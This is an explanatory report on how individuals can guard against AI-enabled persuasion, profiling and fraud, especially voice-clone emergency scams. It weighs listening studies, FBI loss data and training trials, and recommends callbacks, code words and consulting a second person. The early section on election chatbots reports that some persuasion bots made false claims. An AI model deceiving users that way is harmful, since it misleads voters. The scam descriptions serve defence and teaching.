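# What individuals can do to protect themselves from AI manipulation, profiling and fraud

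## The threats, and how to judge a defence

People can protect themselves from AI misuse through habits, settings and arrangements that limit what others can do to them with AI. The three kinds of misuse covered here are manipulation, profiling and fraud. AI manipulation is influence by an AI system that works by hiding its purpose, deceiving or exploiting a weakness, rather than by open argument. Profiling means combining or inferring facts about a person from their data to predict or influence them. The fraud is mainly impersonation, in which a criminal uses AI to pass as somebody the victim trusts. Some protections, such as ringing back on a known number, depend on the person, while banks, platforms and legislators supply others that work without any action by the individual. All three misuses are older than AI, so it helps to ask what AI has made easier in each and what it has not changed.

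### A chatbot with a candidate

Before the 2024 US presidential election, David Rand and colleagues asked 2,306 US citizens how likely they were to vote for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, then randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The bots were instructed to be respectful and factual and to acknowledge the person's views, according to a press summary of the study, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages moved support by two or three points on a 100-point scale. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the study mostly measured the effect of open argument. Even so, some of the bots' claims were false, and more were false when the bot argued for Trump.

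AI has changed the speed and price of such a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots against elite competitive debaters. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that a vote costs $48 to $74 to win by chatbot, against $100 by human persuasion. That comparison favours the chatbot, because it assumes that the chatbot would work as well in the field as in a survey experiment and uses the lowest estimate for the humans.

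Getting people's attention is still hard. In the same study, 8,253 people on Meta's platforms saw an advertisement for the chatbot, and 73 of them had a conversation of any substance with it. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports a similar rate in a real campaign. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, a Democrat-aligned group hired a firm called Convos to text more than a million voters, and got just over 10,000 AI conversations in under three weeks. Both efforts produced roughly one conversation per hundred people approached. This limit does not apply to the general-purpose chatbots that hundreds of millions of people open every week by choice, sometimes to talk about politics.

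### A profile from scraps

Suppose a woman posts under a nickname about a delayed tram, a knee operation and a school reunion, and a data broker (a company that collects and sells data about people with whom it has no direct relationship) sells a file with her address, age band and recent purchases. A patient investigator could always have matched the posts to the file and worked out who she is and what worries her, but that might take an afternoon, which is too long to spend on almost anyone. A language model can do the reading in seconds, which makes it worthwhile to profile people of no particular interest to anyone.

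Conversations can also add to a profile. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes campaign bots that text in a candidate's style, talk with thousands of potential voters at once and record what each one wants. Campaigns use this kind of texting to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The privacy risk remains even when a campaign isn't trying to persuade, because every reply gives it data about the voter.

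Personal information appears to make an AI only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 people and tested three ways of using it. They put each person's opinion and reasons into the chatbot's instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with facts such as age and party, and used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Tailoring added 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added as much as one point. But the conversations were about British policy questions, so the experiments don't show what a system could do with knowledge of a gambling debt or a recent bereavement. Profiles probably matter more for choosing whom to approach and what story to tell them, and fraud depends on both.

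### A call in a relative's voice

DFN's *AI Voice Cloning*, an online safety guide for families, describes how the family-emergency scam call works. The criminal takes a sample of a relative's voice from a public video or a voicemail greeting. About three seconds can be enough to make a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. The criminal uses social media to find background details, such as who is whose grandchild and who is travelling that week. The caller then poses as a panicked grandson, says he is in jail or has had an accident, and begs the listener to tell nobody. A second caller may pose as a lawyer or police officer and press for payment. Current tools can produce the cloned voice live, so the caller can answer questions in it.

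The guide describes a typical call and names no victim. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a documented case from 2019, in which fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice and got a UK energy company to transfer $243,000.

The trick has existed for decades as the "grandparent scam". Callers used to have to pass for a relative using their own voices, and voice cloning removes that difficulty. The scam still relies on urgency, secrecy and an unusual means of payment (wire transfer, gift cards, cryptocurrency or a courier who collects cash), and a defence can target each of these.

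### What the FBI counted in 2025

The fullest official count of financial losses comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It records 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893.3 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime in 2025.

| Type of complaint mentioning AI | Complaints | Reported losses | Share of AI-related losses |
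|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0m | 71% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment orders to firms) | 135 | $30.3m | 3.4% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5m | 2.2% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0m | 2.1% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8m | 2.1% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6m | 1.4% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | 0.8% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9m | 0.3% |

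The family-emergency call, which the FBI calls a "distress" scam, is included in the confidence and romance row. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to it, or about 0.6% of the AI-related total, so the AI scam that safety guides discuss most may account for a very small part of the money. Large losses typically begin when a stranger makes contact by text, social media or a dating app and moves the conversation to a messaging group. There the victim hears about a fake trading platform that shows fake profits. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammers demand taxes and fees. They use AI to write different messages for each target and to make videos of celebrities recommending the scheme. The average reported loss in investment complaints that mentioned AI was about $145,000.

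These figures are uncertain because the FBI applies the AI label when a complaint refers to AI. A victim who never suspected a chatbot goes uncounted, while someone who bought into a fake "AI trading" fund might be counted even if humans wrote every message. The bureau points to the gap between $632 million and the $8.6 billion that people lost to investment fraud of all kinds, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may be right, but the gap alone does not prove it, since some of those frauds presumably used no AI. The types of fraud in the FBI's table also add up to only about $799 million and 13,496 complaints, well short of the totals, and the report does not explain why. The $5 million does not cover every use of a cloned voice, because criminals also use them to order wire transfers from companies.

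The FBI's figures leave out losses that victims never report. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that online crime cost $148.2 billion in 2025, over seven times the reported sum, and that the AI-enabled part cost $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The AI figure is also about seven times the FBI's, so the group seems to have used the same multiplier for both, which would assume that victims of AI fraud report at the same rate as everybody else. Undercounting could also change the ranking of frauds, since a frightened grandparent may be less willing to file a report than an angry investor. But for losses from distress calls to equal those from AI-related investment fraud, the ratio of true to reported losses would have to be more than a hundred times as high for distress calls.

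### Share, uptake, reduction

A defence can work perfectly and still do little good, either because little harm comes by the route it blocks or because few people use it. One line of arithmetic keeps these apart:

*Harm avoided = share of the harm that runs through the route the measure blocks × uptake × reduction among those who use it.*

Uptake is the share of people who use a protection when it matters. Having heard of it or set it up is not enough.

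Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of a population's fraud losses come from callers posing as relatives. Suppose also that 20% of people have agreed on a secret code word that their relatives can use to prove who they are, and remember to ask for it during the call. If asking halves these people's losses from such calls, code words prevent 3% of all fraud losses (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03).

If an equally strong protection applied to the same route by default, nobody would have to remember anything. Uptake would rise to 1, and the protection would prevent 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 = 15% of losses. Even a default that cut losses on that route by only a fifth would prevent 6%, twice as much as the code word.

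The calculation is different for an individual. Someone who is certain to ask for the code word has an uptake of 1 and gets the full 15%, regardless of what other people do. It is hard to be certain, though, because the caller's script is designed to make the listener forget to ask.

A defence can reduce total harm by no more than the share caused by the threat it addresses. If the FBI's figures were complete, a flawless defence against distress-call scams, used by everyone, would remove about 0.6% of reported AI-related losses. A defence that takes five minutes is still worth adopting, since a family can lose its savings to one of these calls, but it isn't enough on its own.

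The formula tends to overstate a measure's benefit. The people who adopt a measure are often careful and stood to lose less anyway. If the 20% with a code word account for only 10% of the losses, the 3% above shrinks to 1.5%. Criminals can also switch from phone calls to text messages, which offsets some of the harm avoided. For manipulation and profiling, where the harm is a changed vote or an exposed illness, the first number in the formula is usually a guess.

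### What counts as evidence

The third factor, the reduction among users, ought to come from a randomised experiment, in which researchers choose at random who gets the protection. With enough people, this makes the two groups alike in age, wealth and wariness, so any difference in their later outcomes comes from the protection and not from the sort of person who wanted it. Comparing families that have a code word with families that don't would mix up the effect of the code word with the effect of being the sort of family that chooses one.

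The strength of the evidence for a defence depends heavily on what the researchers measured. The weakest evidence is that people know more, or say they would act differently. A change in what they do is better, such as hanging up on a simulated scam call, and fewer real losses would be best. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge UK adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, and measured both opinions and signatures. Across 15 versions of the conversation, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was only 0.05, where 1 would mean that the two rise in step. In a second study of eight strategies, the one that increased agreement most increased signing least. Fifteen versions are too few to rule out a moderate link, and the research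 tested persuasion, not protection, but the results are a clear reason not to infer behaviour from questionnaire answers.

Trials that count real losses are hard to run because losses are rare. If one person in 200 lost money to a given scam each year (again an invented figure) and a measure halved that rate, researchers would need to follow roughly 19,000 people for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, whereas a questionnaire after a training video needs only a few hundred people and an afternoon.

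Some protections need no such trial for the third factor, because the way they work settles it. If a bank holds a payment for a day, the payment is delayed whatever the customer believed about the caller. The open question for these protections is how many people use them, and the only way to learn that is to watch what people do.

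## Checking whether a caller or a request is real

Repeated tests have found that listening for something wrong with a caller's voice gives people too little protection against voice-cloning fraud. There are good reasons to expect checks that don't depend on the sound of the voice to work better, but almost no experiments have tested them.

### How well people hear a fake

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) is the largest listening study so far, with 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game. Each round played one clip of English speech, which was equally likely to be a real recording or the output of one of 138 speech systems. Players could replay the clip as often as they liked before choosing "real" or "fake", and then saw the right answer. They caught 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% that 472 players caught in a 2021 version of the game.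 But they recognised only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7% in 2021.

Müller and Choong conclude that people have not become worse at hearing fakes but now distrust real speech more. That may be right, although the two games used different collections of speech, so the clips could explain part of the drop. The steady figure for fakes also doesn't show the difference between kinds of software. Players caught 75.4% of the clips from an older type of speech system but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which anybody can buy. Age and native language made no clear difference, and people who rated themselves experts in IT scored only about four points higher than the rest.

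AI voices may be even harder to recognise in scam calls. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls, half read by people and half by AI voices, with the same "ums" and pauses written into both. The listeners classified 37.5% correctly, which is worse than chance, and they were often fairly confident. They tended to take hesitation and emotion as signs of a human, but the AI voices had plenty of both. The exact figure means little, because there were so few listeners and only four voices, two of them human. A score so far below half may reflect which voices the researchers chose.

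For a scammer posing as someone's grandson, sounding like him matters more than sounding human. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes a study that cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and asked 304 listeners whether pairs of clips came from the same speaker. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, listeners answered "same" about 80% of the time. They seldom made that mistake with two real people who sounded alike (the median was 11%), so they were not simply answering "same" to every pair. The researchers had not mentioned AI to this group. A second group of 300 people, who knew that some clips were AI-generated, correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

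### Familiar voices

All the voices in these experiments belonged to strangers, and many people expect to do better with a voice they know. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 37 Americans aged 70 to 94, one of whom could not believe they would fall for a fake voice.

The evidence on whether knowing a voice helps people spot a fake is thin and contradictory. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 28 Spanish listeners on celebrity interviews. They were right 76.7% of the time about voices they knew and 73.9% about voices they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy rose from about 50% for unfamiliar voices to about 80%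 for familiar ones. *Synthetic celebs, fabricated family*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, points the other way. Its 120 participants identified 63% of the AI clips when the speaker seemed to be Donald Trump and about 73% when he seemed to be Linus Sebastian, who has a smaller following. Familiarity can mislead because a clip seems more genuine when it fits what the listener already believes about the person. One participant decided that a speaker must really be Trump because he sounded like an idiot.

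Knowing a celebrity's voice is different from knowing a family member's. *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices* compared how people react to clones of a friend and of a stranger. Listeners who knew the speaker were sensitive to how accurate the clone was, and found clones less trustworthy than recordings or about equally trustworthy. Strangers tended to prefer the clones. A poor clone may therefore put off a close friend, but the experiment asked for impressions and did not test whether the friend would notice a fraud. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) review 12 listening studies in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*. In one of them, a German university lecturer's own audience heard a clone of the lecturer's voice and recognised the clone as fake only 37% of the time.

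The experiment closest to a real scam is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), from the German cybersecurity institute CISPA. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person lent their voice for cloning, and the other received a call in that voice that appeared to come from the real person's number. The combination was highly persuasive, and the people who answered did what the caller asked. Fourteen participants are too few to show how often this would happen in general, but the study does show that a familiar voice on a familiar number doesn't prove who is calling.

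### What a verdict of "fake" is worth

If few calls are fake, a listener with around 70% accuracy will be wrong about most of the calls they judge to be fake. Suppose a listener does as well as Müller and Choong's players, and 1 in 100 incoming calls is fake. Out of 10,000 calls, 100 are fake, and the listener catches 71 of them. The listener also mistakes 35.9% of the 9,900 real calls for fakes, which is 3,554 calls. Of the 3,625 calls the listener judges to be fake, only 71, or about 2%, are fake. If half of all calls were fake, the listener would be right about 66% of the time when judging a call to be fake.

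| Share of calls that are fake | Chance of a fake when the voice sounds fake | Chance of a fake when the voice sounds real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 50% | 66% | 31% |
| 90% | 95% | 80% |

In every row, a fake-sounding voice roughly doubles the odds that the call is fake, and a real-sounding voice roughly halves them. At the 2021 players' accuracy, a fake-sounding voice would have multiplied the odds by 2.7, so how a voice sounds is now weaker evidence.

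The caller's request probably shifts the odds of fraud much more than the voice does. Few ordinary calls are fake, but fraud is more likely when a caller claims to be a relative in trouble, needs money within the hour and begs the listener to tell nobody. Nobody seems to have measured how many such calls are fraudulent, but if half are, a caller who sounds genuine still has a 31% chance of being a fraud. Such a request is therefore a better reason to check than anything in the voice, and the listener should check even when the voice is convincing.

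Detection software would help, but less than you might expect from its accuracy. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time in the game. If it made errors equally often on real and fake speech, and 1 call in 100 were fake, only about 15% of the calls it flagged would be fake. Detectors also tend to do badly on speech systems that were not included in their training. Barrington and colleagues add that most forensic tools do not work during a call, and that software that did would have to monitor private conversations.

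### From a listening game to a real call

The figures in the table are based on players' accuracy in a game, and there are reasons to think people would do worse on the phone. Players knew that some of the clips were fake, had nothing else to focus on, and could listen again. They were also volunteers, mostly young.

Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*, tested whether people notice a cloned voice when they haven't been warned about it. They told 31 people in the Czech Republic that they were trying out voice messages, and played a quiz with them over WhatsApp. The narrator sent five messages, each with three claims about a country, and participants had to find the false one. One message used a clone of the narrator's voice. Although the researchers had asked participants to report anything unusual, only one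 person (3.2%) noticed the clone. Twelve experts had rated the clone as only fair, three out of five, so even a mediocre imitation can go unnoticed when people are concentrating on what is being said. But participants had no reason to be suspicious, and a sudden demand for money might have made them listen more carefully.

Some features of the game, however, made fakes harder to detect. It played clips from the most deceptive speech systems more often than clips from the easier ones, which lowered players' scores. A short clip also gives a listener little to go on besides the sound, while an impostor on a real call can get a family fact wrong. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, and suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. Their follow-up test, with 30 new listeners, could not separate the effect of length from that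 of spontaneity. A long conversation also gives a criminal more time to frighten the listener, and that risk outweighs a small gain in accuracy.

The effect of fear on people's ability to recognise a cloned voice remains unstudied. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a light memory task while they listened to clones of newsreaders. The task generally did not reduce their accuracy, but remembering items in a sequence is very different from hearing one's child cry for help. Practice helps only a little. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played 30 people about 12 minutes of voices labelled "human" or "AI". The listeners' brain responses to the two kinds of speech changed, but they got hardly any better at telling them apart. Müller and Choong's players improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after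 fifteen, with the right answer shown every time, and levelled off soon afterwards.

### What to do when a caller wants something

The alternative is a fixed routine that gives the same protection whether the clone is terrible or perfect:

1. Stop as soon as a caller asks for money, a password or a security code, or asks for secrecy.
2. End the call.
3. Call the person or institution back on a number that was already saved, or that appears on a bank card or statement.
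4. If that does not settle the matter, ask for the code word.
5. Talk to a second person before paying anything.

Stopping at any request for something of value works because the criminal has to make one eventually, however convincing the voice and story are. LaRubbio and colleagues' participants thought highly of code words, but a person has to suspect the call before using one, and that gets harder as voice clones improve. A rule about requests is easier to follow because it applies to genuine calls too, so nobody has to suspect anything. Even so, a panicked person may not follow it. Jennifer DeStefano, an American mother whom criminals tried to deceive with an imitation of her 15-year-old daughter's voice, told a Senate subcommittee that hardly anyone stops a loved one in despair to check who they are.

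Ending the call stops the caller from directing the conversation. Hanging up can feel impossible when the caller claims to be holding a hostage, as DeStefano's did. Then someone else in the house can make the checks on another phone while the first person keeps the caller talking. DeStefano believed the voice completely until she learned from outside the call that her daughter was safe on a ski trip.

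A callback works because the criminal controls what the incoming call looks like but not where an outgoing call goes. Faking the number on the recipient's screen is trivial, as Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2024) point out in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*. But if the victim dials the grandson's saved number, the grandson's own phone rings, even if the scammer faked that number. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, advises using a trusted number and never the one that called. This matters most when the scammer hasn't faked the number but says, "This is my new phone," because calling that number back would reach the scammer.

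Callers often prepare for a callback by saying that the relative's phone is lost, broken or in a police locker. The relative may also really be unreachable, which worried some of LaRubbio and colleagues' participants. An unanswered callback therefore doesn't show whether the call was genuine, and the next step is to ring someone who would know where the relative is, such as a partner, a flatmate or a school. One participant would ask the caller who else in the family knew about the problem, and then phone that person. If the caller says the relative has been arrested, ringing the police station on its published number is another way to check.

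A callback can also fail when criminals have taken over the relative's messaging account, because a reply in the same chat reaches the criminal, who may answer a voice call there with the cloned voice. An ordinary phone call avoids this unless the criminals have also moved the relative's phone number to their own device. The general rule is to check through a different channel from the one that carried the request.

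### Choosing and using a code word

A code word is useful when a callback gets no answer, or when a relative really is calling from a stranger's phone. A scammer can clone a person's voice from recordings, but can't learn from them a code word that the person never says in public. The word is also hard to guess, because a caller gets one try before the listener hangs up, while a criminal trying to break into an account may be able to test thousands of passwords. In Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, Hany Farid, a co-author of the clone study by Barrington and colleagues, calls the code word simple and "nontrivial to subvert", provided that people have the clarity of mind to ask for it.

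Most of the failures come from how families choose and keep the word. The National Cybersecurity Alliance advises against common words, and against birthdays and pets' names, which a stranger could find online. It also suggests practising and using different words with different groups. Farid and his wife quiz each other now and then, because a rarely used word is easy to forget. When an editor at Scientific American proposed a question that only the family could answer, a relative immediately typed the answer into a group text. The family rightly started again, since anyone who later got into one of their accounts could have read it. Agreeing on the word in person avoids the problem.

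Questions about family life can also test a caller, and they need no preparation. A participant in LaRubbio and colleagues' study got a call from someone who said, "grandma, you don't know my name?" She answered that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. But an AI system can collect the names of grandchildren, schools and pets from social media in seconds, so a secret that the family has never posted is a safer test.

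Whoever receives the request should ask for the word and never say it first. Otherwise a criminal can phone the son, pretend to be the mother, and get the word to use on her later. Another Scientific American editor and his brother avoid the risk of a stolen word by linking their phones to the same authenticator app, which generates a new six-digit code at short intervals. One brother asks for the code, the other reads out the first three digits, and the first replies with the last three. This confirms each brother's identity to the other, and a criminal who overhears the code cannot use it the following week. The method takes more effort than a shared word, and it fails if one of them really has lost his phone.

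A wrong or missing answer should lead to more checking, because a real grandson who has just been in a car crash may well forget the code word. A right answer is much stronger evidence that the caller is real than a wrong answer is that the caller is a fraud, as long as the word has stayed secret.

### A second person

Before sending any money, the person who took the call should describe it to someone who has not spoken to the caller. Someone who has not heard the sobbing voice can ask simple questions, such as why a court would want gift cards. The victim must choose this second person, since the "lawyer" or "police officer" who comes on the line next is often part of the fraud. Callers demand secrecy to prevent this conversation, so a request for secrecy is a reason to stop.

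This step depends on having someone to ask and being willing to ask them. *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2026), from Australia's ADM+S Centre, notes that shame keeps many victims from talking about scams and that some people have little access to trusted support. A family can make asking easier by agreeing beforehand that nobody will mock a false alarm.

The centre also suggests limiting public recordings of one's voice. This is harmless, but cloning a voice takes so little speech that few people can keep strangers from getting enough. The routine above is meant to work even if the criminal already has the voice.

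Of these checks, only involving a second person is likely to help against the investment frauds behind most of the AI-related losses that the FBI counted. A victim who has only dealt with a stranger has no real person to call back.

### The evidence for callbacks and code words

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to use code words or callbacks and then compared how many fell for a scam. The arguments for both are based on how they work and on what people report. The participants in the CISPA study saw no immediate defence other than code words, but they were giving their opinion after a call, and the researchers did not test whether a code word would have stopped it.

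Individual accounts suggest that families come up with code words by themselves. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people prove their identity to government services, one participant described a neighbour who lost $15,000 to a fake family-emergency call. Her family then set up code words without guidance from any institution. Many of LaRubbio and colleagues' participants had also agreed on words with relatives, but they were one group from a single retirement community, which is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

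If a person calls the grandson's saved number and he answers, safe, the fraud fails. It is unknown how many frightened people would make that call or remember to ask for the code word. Researchers could find out by adapting the CISPA design, giving half of the families a code word, waiting a few months, and then placing a simulated call. This would take far fewer people than a trial that waits for real losses, but deceiving people, even briefly, raises ethical problems.

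### Video calls and payment requests at work

Seeing the caller on video helps less than one might expect. Müller and Choong cite a meta-analysis of 56 studies, with 86,155 participants, in which people identified deepfakes of all kinds correctly 55.5% of the time and did best with audio, at 62%. For video, Malinka and colleagues report accuracy as low as 20% for the best fakes and above 80% for poor ones. Checking for odd blinking or blurred edges may therefore expose poor fakes but give people false reassurance about convincing ones.

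In the best-known case, a finance worker at a multinational firm in Hong Kong received an unusual message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The worker was suspicious, but then joined a video conference with deepfake versions of the officer and several colleagues. According to Malinka and colleagues, the realistic faces and voices convinced the worker, who transferred $25 million. The presence of several colleagues did not show that the meeting was real, because people who control a meeting can fake several participants as easily as one. Calling the officer on the number in the company's directory would probably have exposed the fraud.

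On an ordinary family video call, too, a person can hang up and call the saved contact, or ask for the code word. Asking the caller to turn sideways or wave a hand in front of their face, as is often advised, is another detection test and will become less reliable as deepfake software improves.

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that organisations should treat any voice or face as potentially fake until someone has verified it. Employees can apply this to any new payee, change of bank details or urgent transfer by calling a number from the firm's own records, never one from the email or invoice that made the request. A second employee should check independently before approving the payment, because the same fake meeting could fool them both. The National Cybersecurity Alliance also recommends code words for teams that confirm financial transactions.

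A firm, unlike a family, can make the check compulsory. Its payment system can block a payment until two people have approved it, so the check doesn't depend on one worried employee remembering the rule. Fraudsters usually try to get round this by posing as someone senior, such as a chief executive who calls late on a Friday, angry about the delay. An employee whose firm has no such rule can ask for a written one, which should also say that nobody will get into trouble for calling the boss back.

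### When the call is real

Müller and Choong's players mistook more than a third of the real recordings for fakes. If people learn mainly to listen for AI, they will sometimes hang up on a relative who needs them. Real speech may also lose its value as evidence in court or in journalism, and Müller and Choong want awareness campaigns to address excessive scepticism as well as deepfakes. Participants in other studies were less suspicious. Barrington and colleagues' listeners, for instance, judged real voices more accurately than clones. It is too early to say that distrust of real audio is rising everywhere, but warnings about fakes could well increase it.

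Refusing to answer calls has a similar drawback. One participant in LaRubbio and colleagues' study followed a grandson's advice that anyone with something important to say will leave a message. Participants who ignored all unknown callers said they had missed important information, including urgent medical notifications. The drawback is greater for blind people, since some rely on the telephone as their main accessible way of dealing with government offices.

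Calling back reduces the harm from both doubting a real relative and trusting an impostor. If the caller really was a grandson, the check takes a minute or two and may annoy him. A person who relies on the voice alone may abandon him when he needs help, or lose their savings to a fraudster. In a real emergency, the police, an ambulance or a relative nearby can usually help faster than a bank transfer, and it is hard to think of a real crisis that only an immediate, secret payment can solve.

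## Training, account security and payment limits

A callback or a code word helps only if a frightened person remembers it during the call. People can also prepare before a scam arrives, either by learning to recognise scams or by securing their accounts, phones and credit files so that a criminal gains little even when the scam goes unrecognised. In most trials, training has changed people's behaviour only slightly. A security setting can block one route of attack almost completely, but it leaves other routes open, and no setting fully protects against payments that victims make themselves.

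### Lessons for the public

The best evidence for training comes from postal fraud, in which letters tell people they have won a lottery or a holiday and must pay to claim it. When US postal inspectors identify an address the criminals use, they hold the envelopes sent there and return them to the victims. *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,253 past victims, which used the return addresses on those envelopes. The control group got its payment back with a return-to-sender sticker and no explanation. Others also received warning material. *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema) describes two versions: a letter on how to recognise scams, and a series of varied mailings that encouraged people to see themselves as fraud fighters. The inspectors then monitored the post for four months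 to see who paid a scammer again.

The campaign cut repeat victimisation by five percentage points (p = 0.029, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time). Langton and DeLiema give the relative reduction as 22%. If both figures describe the same comparison, the rate fell from about 23% to about 18%, and the campaign spared one household for every 20 it reached. The p-value implies a wide 95% confidence interval, from roughly 0.5 to 9.5 points. The trial counted actual payments to criminals, which hardly any other study of training has done. However, it did not count losses by phone or online, and it reached only people who had just been defrauded, who may heed warnings more than others would.

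Lessons on spotting scam emails may mostly make people more suspicious of everything. In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) asked 106 adults aged 18 to 34 and 108 aged 54 to 81 to sort 24 emails, half of them scams. One group then read about common signs of a scam, such as a wrong sender address, misspellings, urgency and requests to click a link or give sensitive information. A second group read about the signs and practised finding them, and a control group had no lesson. Everyone then sorted 24 new emails.

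| Group | Scam emails recognised afterwards | Real emails recognised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 67% | 63% |
| Read about the signs | 80% | 54% |
| Read about the signs and practised | 81% | 46% |

The lessons made people more likely to answer "scam" whether or not an email was one, but did not make them better at telling scams from real emails. In an inbox of 100 emails with 10 scams, someone who had practised would catch one or two more scams than an untrained person and distrust about 15 more real emails. Alberts and colleagues see the added caution as useful, and it may be, since ignoring a real email usually does less harm than paying a criminal. But the harm is greater if people ignore their bank or their doctor, and Müller and Choong found the same problem with real voices.

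Practising a scam conversation seems to teach people more than reading about one. In *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 144 people in China, all aged 50 or over, the same reading material and then split them at random into four groups. One group chatted with an AI model that played a scammer, one tried to talk an AI "victim" out of being defrauded, one read a scam conversation, and one did nothing more. Straight afterwards, participants read a scam conversation and picked out the tricks in it from a list of six. Those who had chatted with the scammer or the victim did better than those who had only read the material. Those who had helped the victim did best, perhaps because they kept talking. Their chats covered all the tricks 90% of the time, against 35% for people facing the scammer, many of whom lost interest and ended the conversation, which is the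 right response to a real scammer.

About a month later, 84 participants took a similar test, and the groups no longer differed reliably. The trained groups' scores had held steady while the control group's had risen slightly, and most groups had fewer than 20 people left, so this does not show that the lesson wore off. The test included no honest conversations, so it could not show whether the training also made people suspicious of those. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people who advised others against fraudulent telemarketing became less susceptible themselves. If that holds up, asking an older relative to help warn the family may work better than lecturing that relative.

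### Phishing tests at work

Much larger trials have taken place in workplaces. Phishing uses messages that appear to come from a trusted sender to get people to click a link, enter a password or open a harmful file. Many employers send fake phishing emails to their own staff and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of these tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US medical centre. The employer had randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, which saw only an error page after clicking. The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, whose click rate averaged about 14% across the ten emails, so training prevented about one click in eight. Click rates varied far more by email,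 from under 2% for a fake Outlook password notice to 31% for a fake change to the vacation policy.

The lessons had little chance to work because only about a tenth of employees clicked and saw one in a typical month, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email. But people who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with, and Ho and colleagues leave open whether the lesson caused the difference.

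*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested compulsory training given before the fake email. It randomly assigned 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm to video lectures, lectures with exercises, or no training until the study was over. 9.8% of the untrained and 10.5% of the trained employees clicked (p = 0.450). The untrained group had only 462 people, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego, though a large benefit is unlikely. The firm's staff had also rated each email's difficulty on a scale from NIST, the US standards agency, on which an email is harder if it has fewer visible mistakes and fits better with the recipient's work. Click rates rose from 7.0% on easy emails to 15.0% on hard ones.

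Some studies have found that phishing lessons backfire. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that giving people a lesson after they clicked did not make them more resilient and could make them more susceptible. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, estimated from the records of 19,341 university staff that clicking on a test email and seeing its lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next one by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suspect that people become bolder when a mistake has no consequences. The university did not randomise who got a lesson, so their estimate relies on statistical adjustment, and they attribute most repeat clicking to lasting differences between people.

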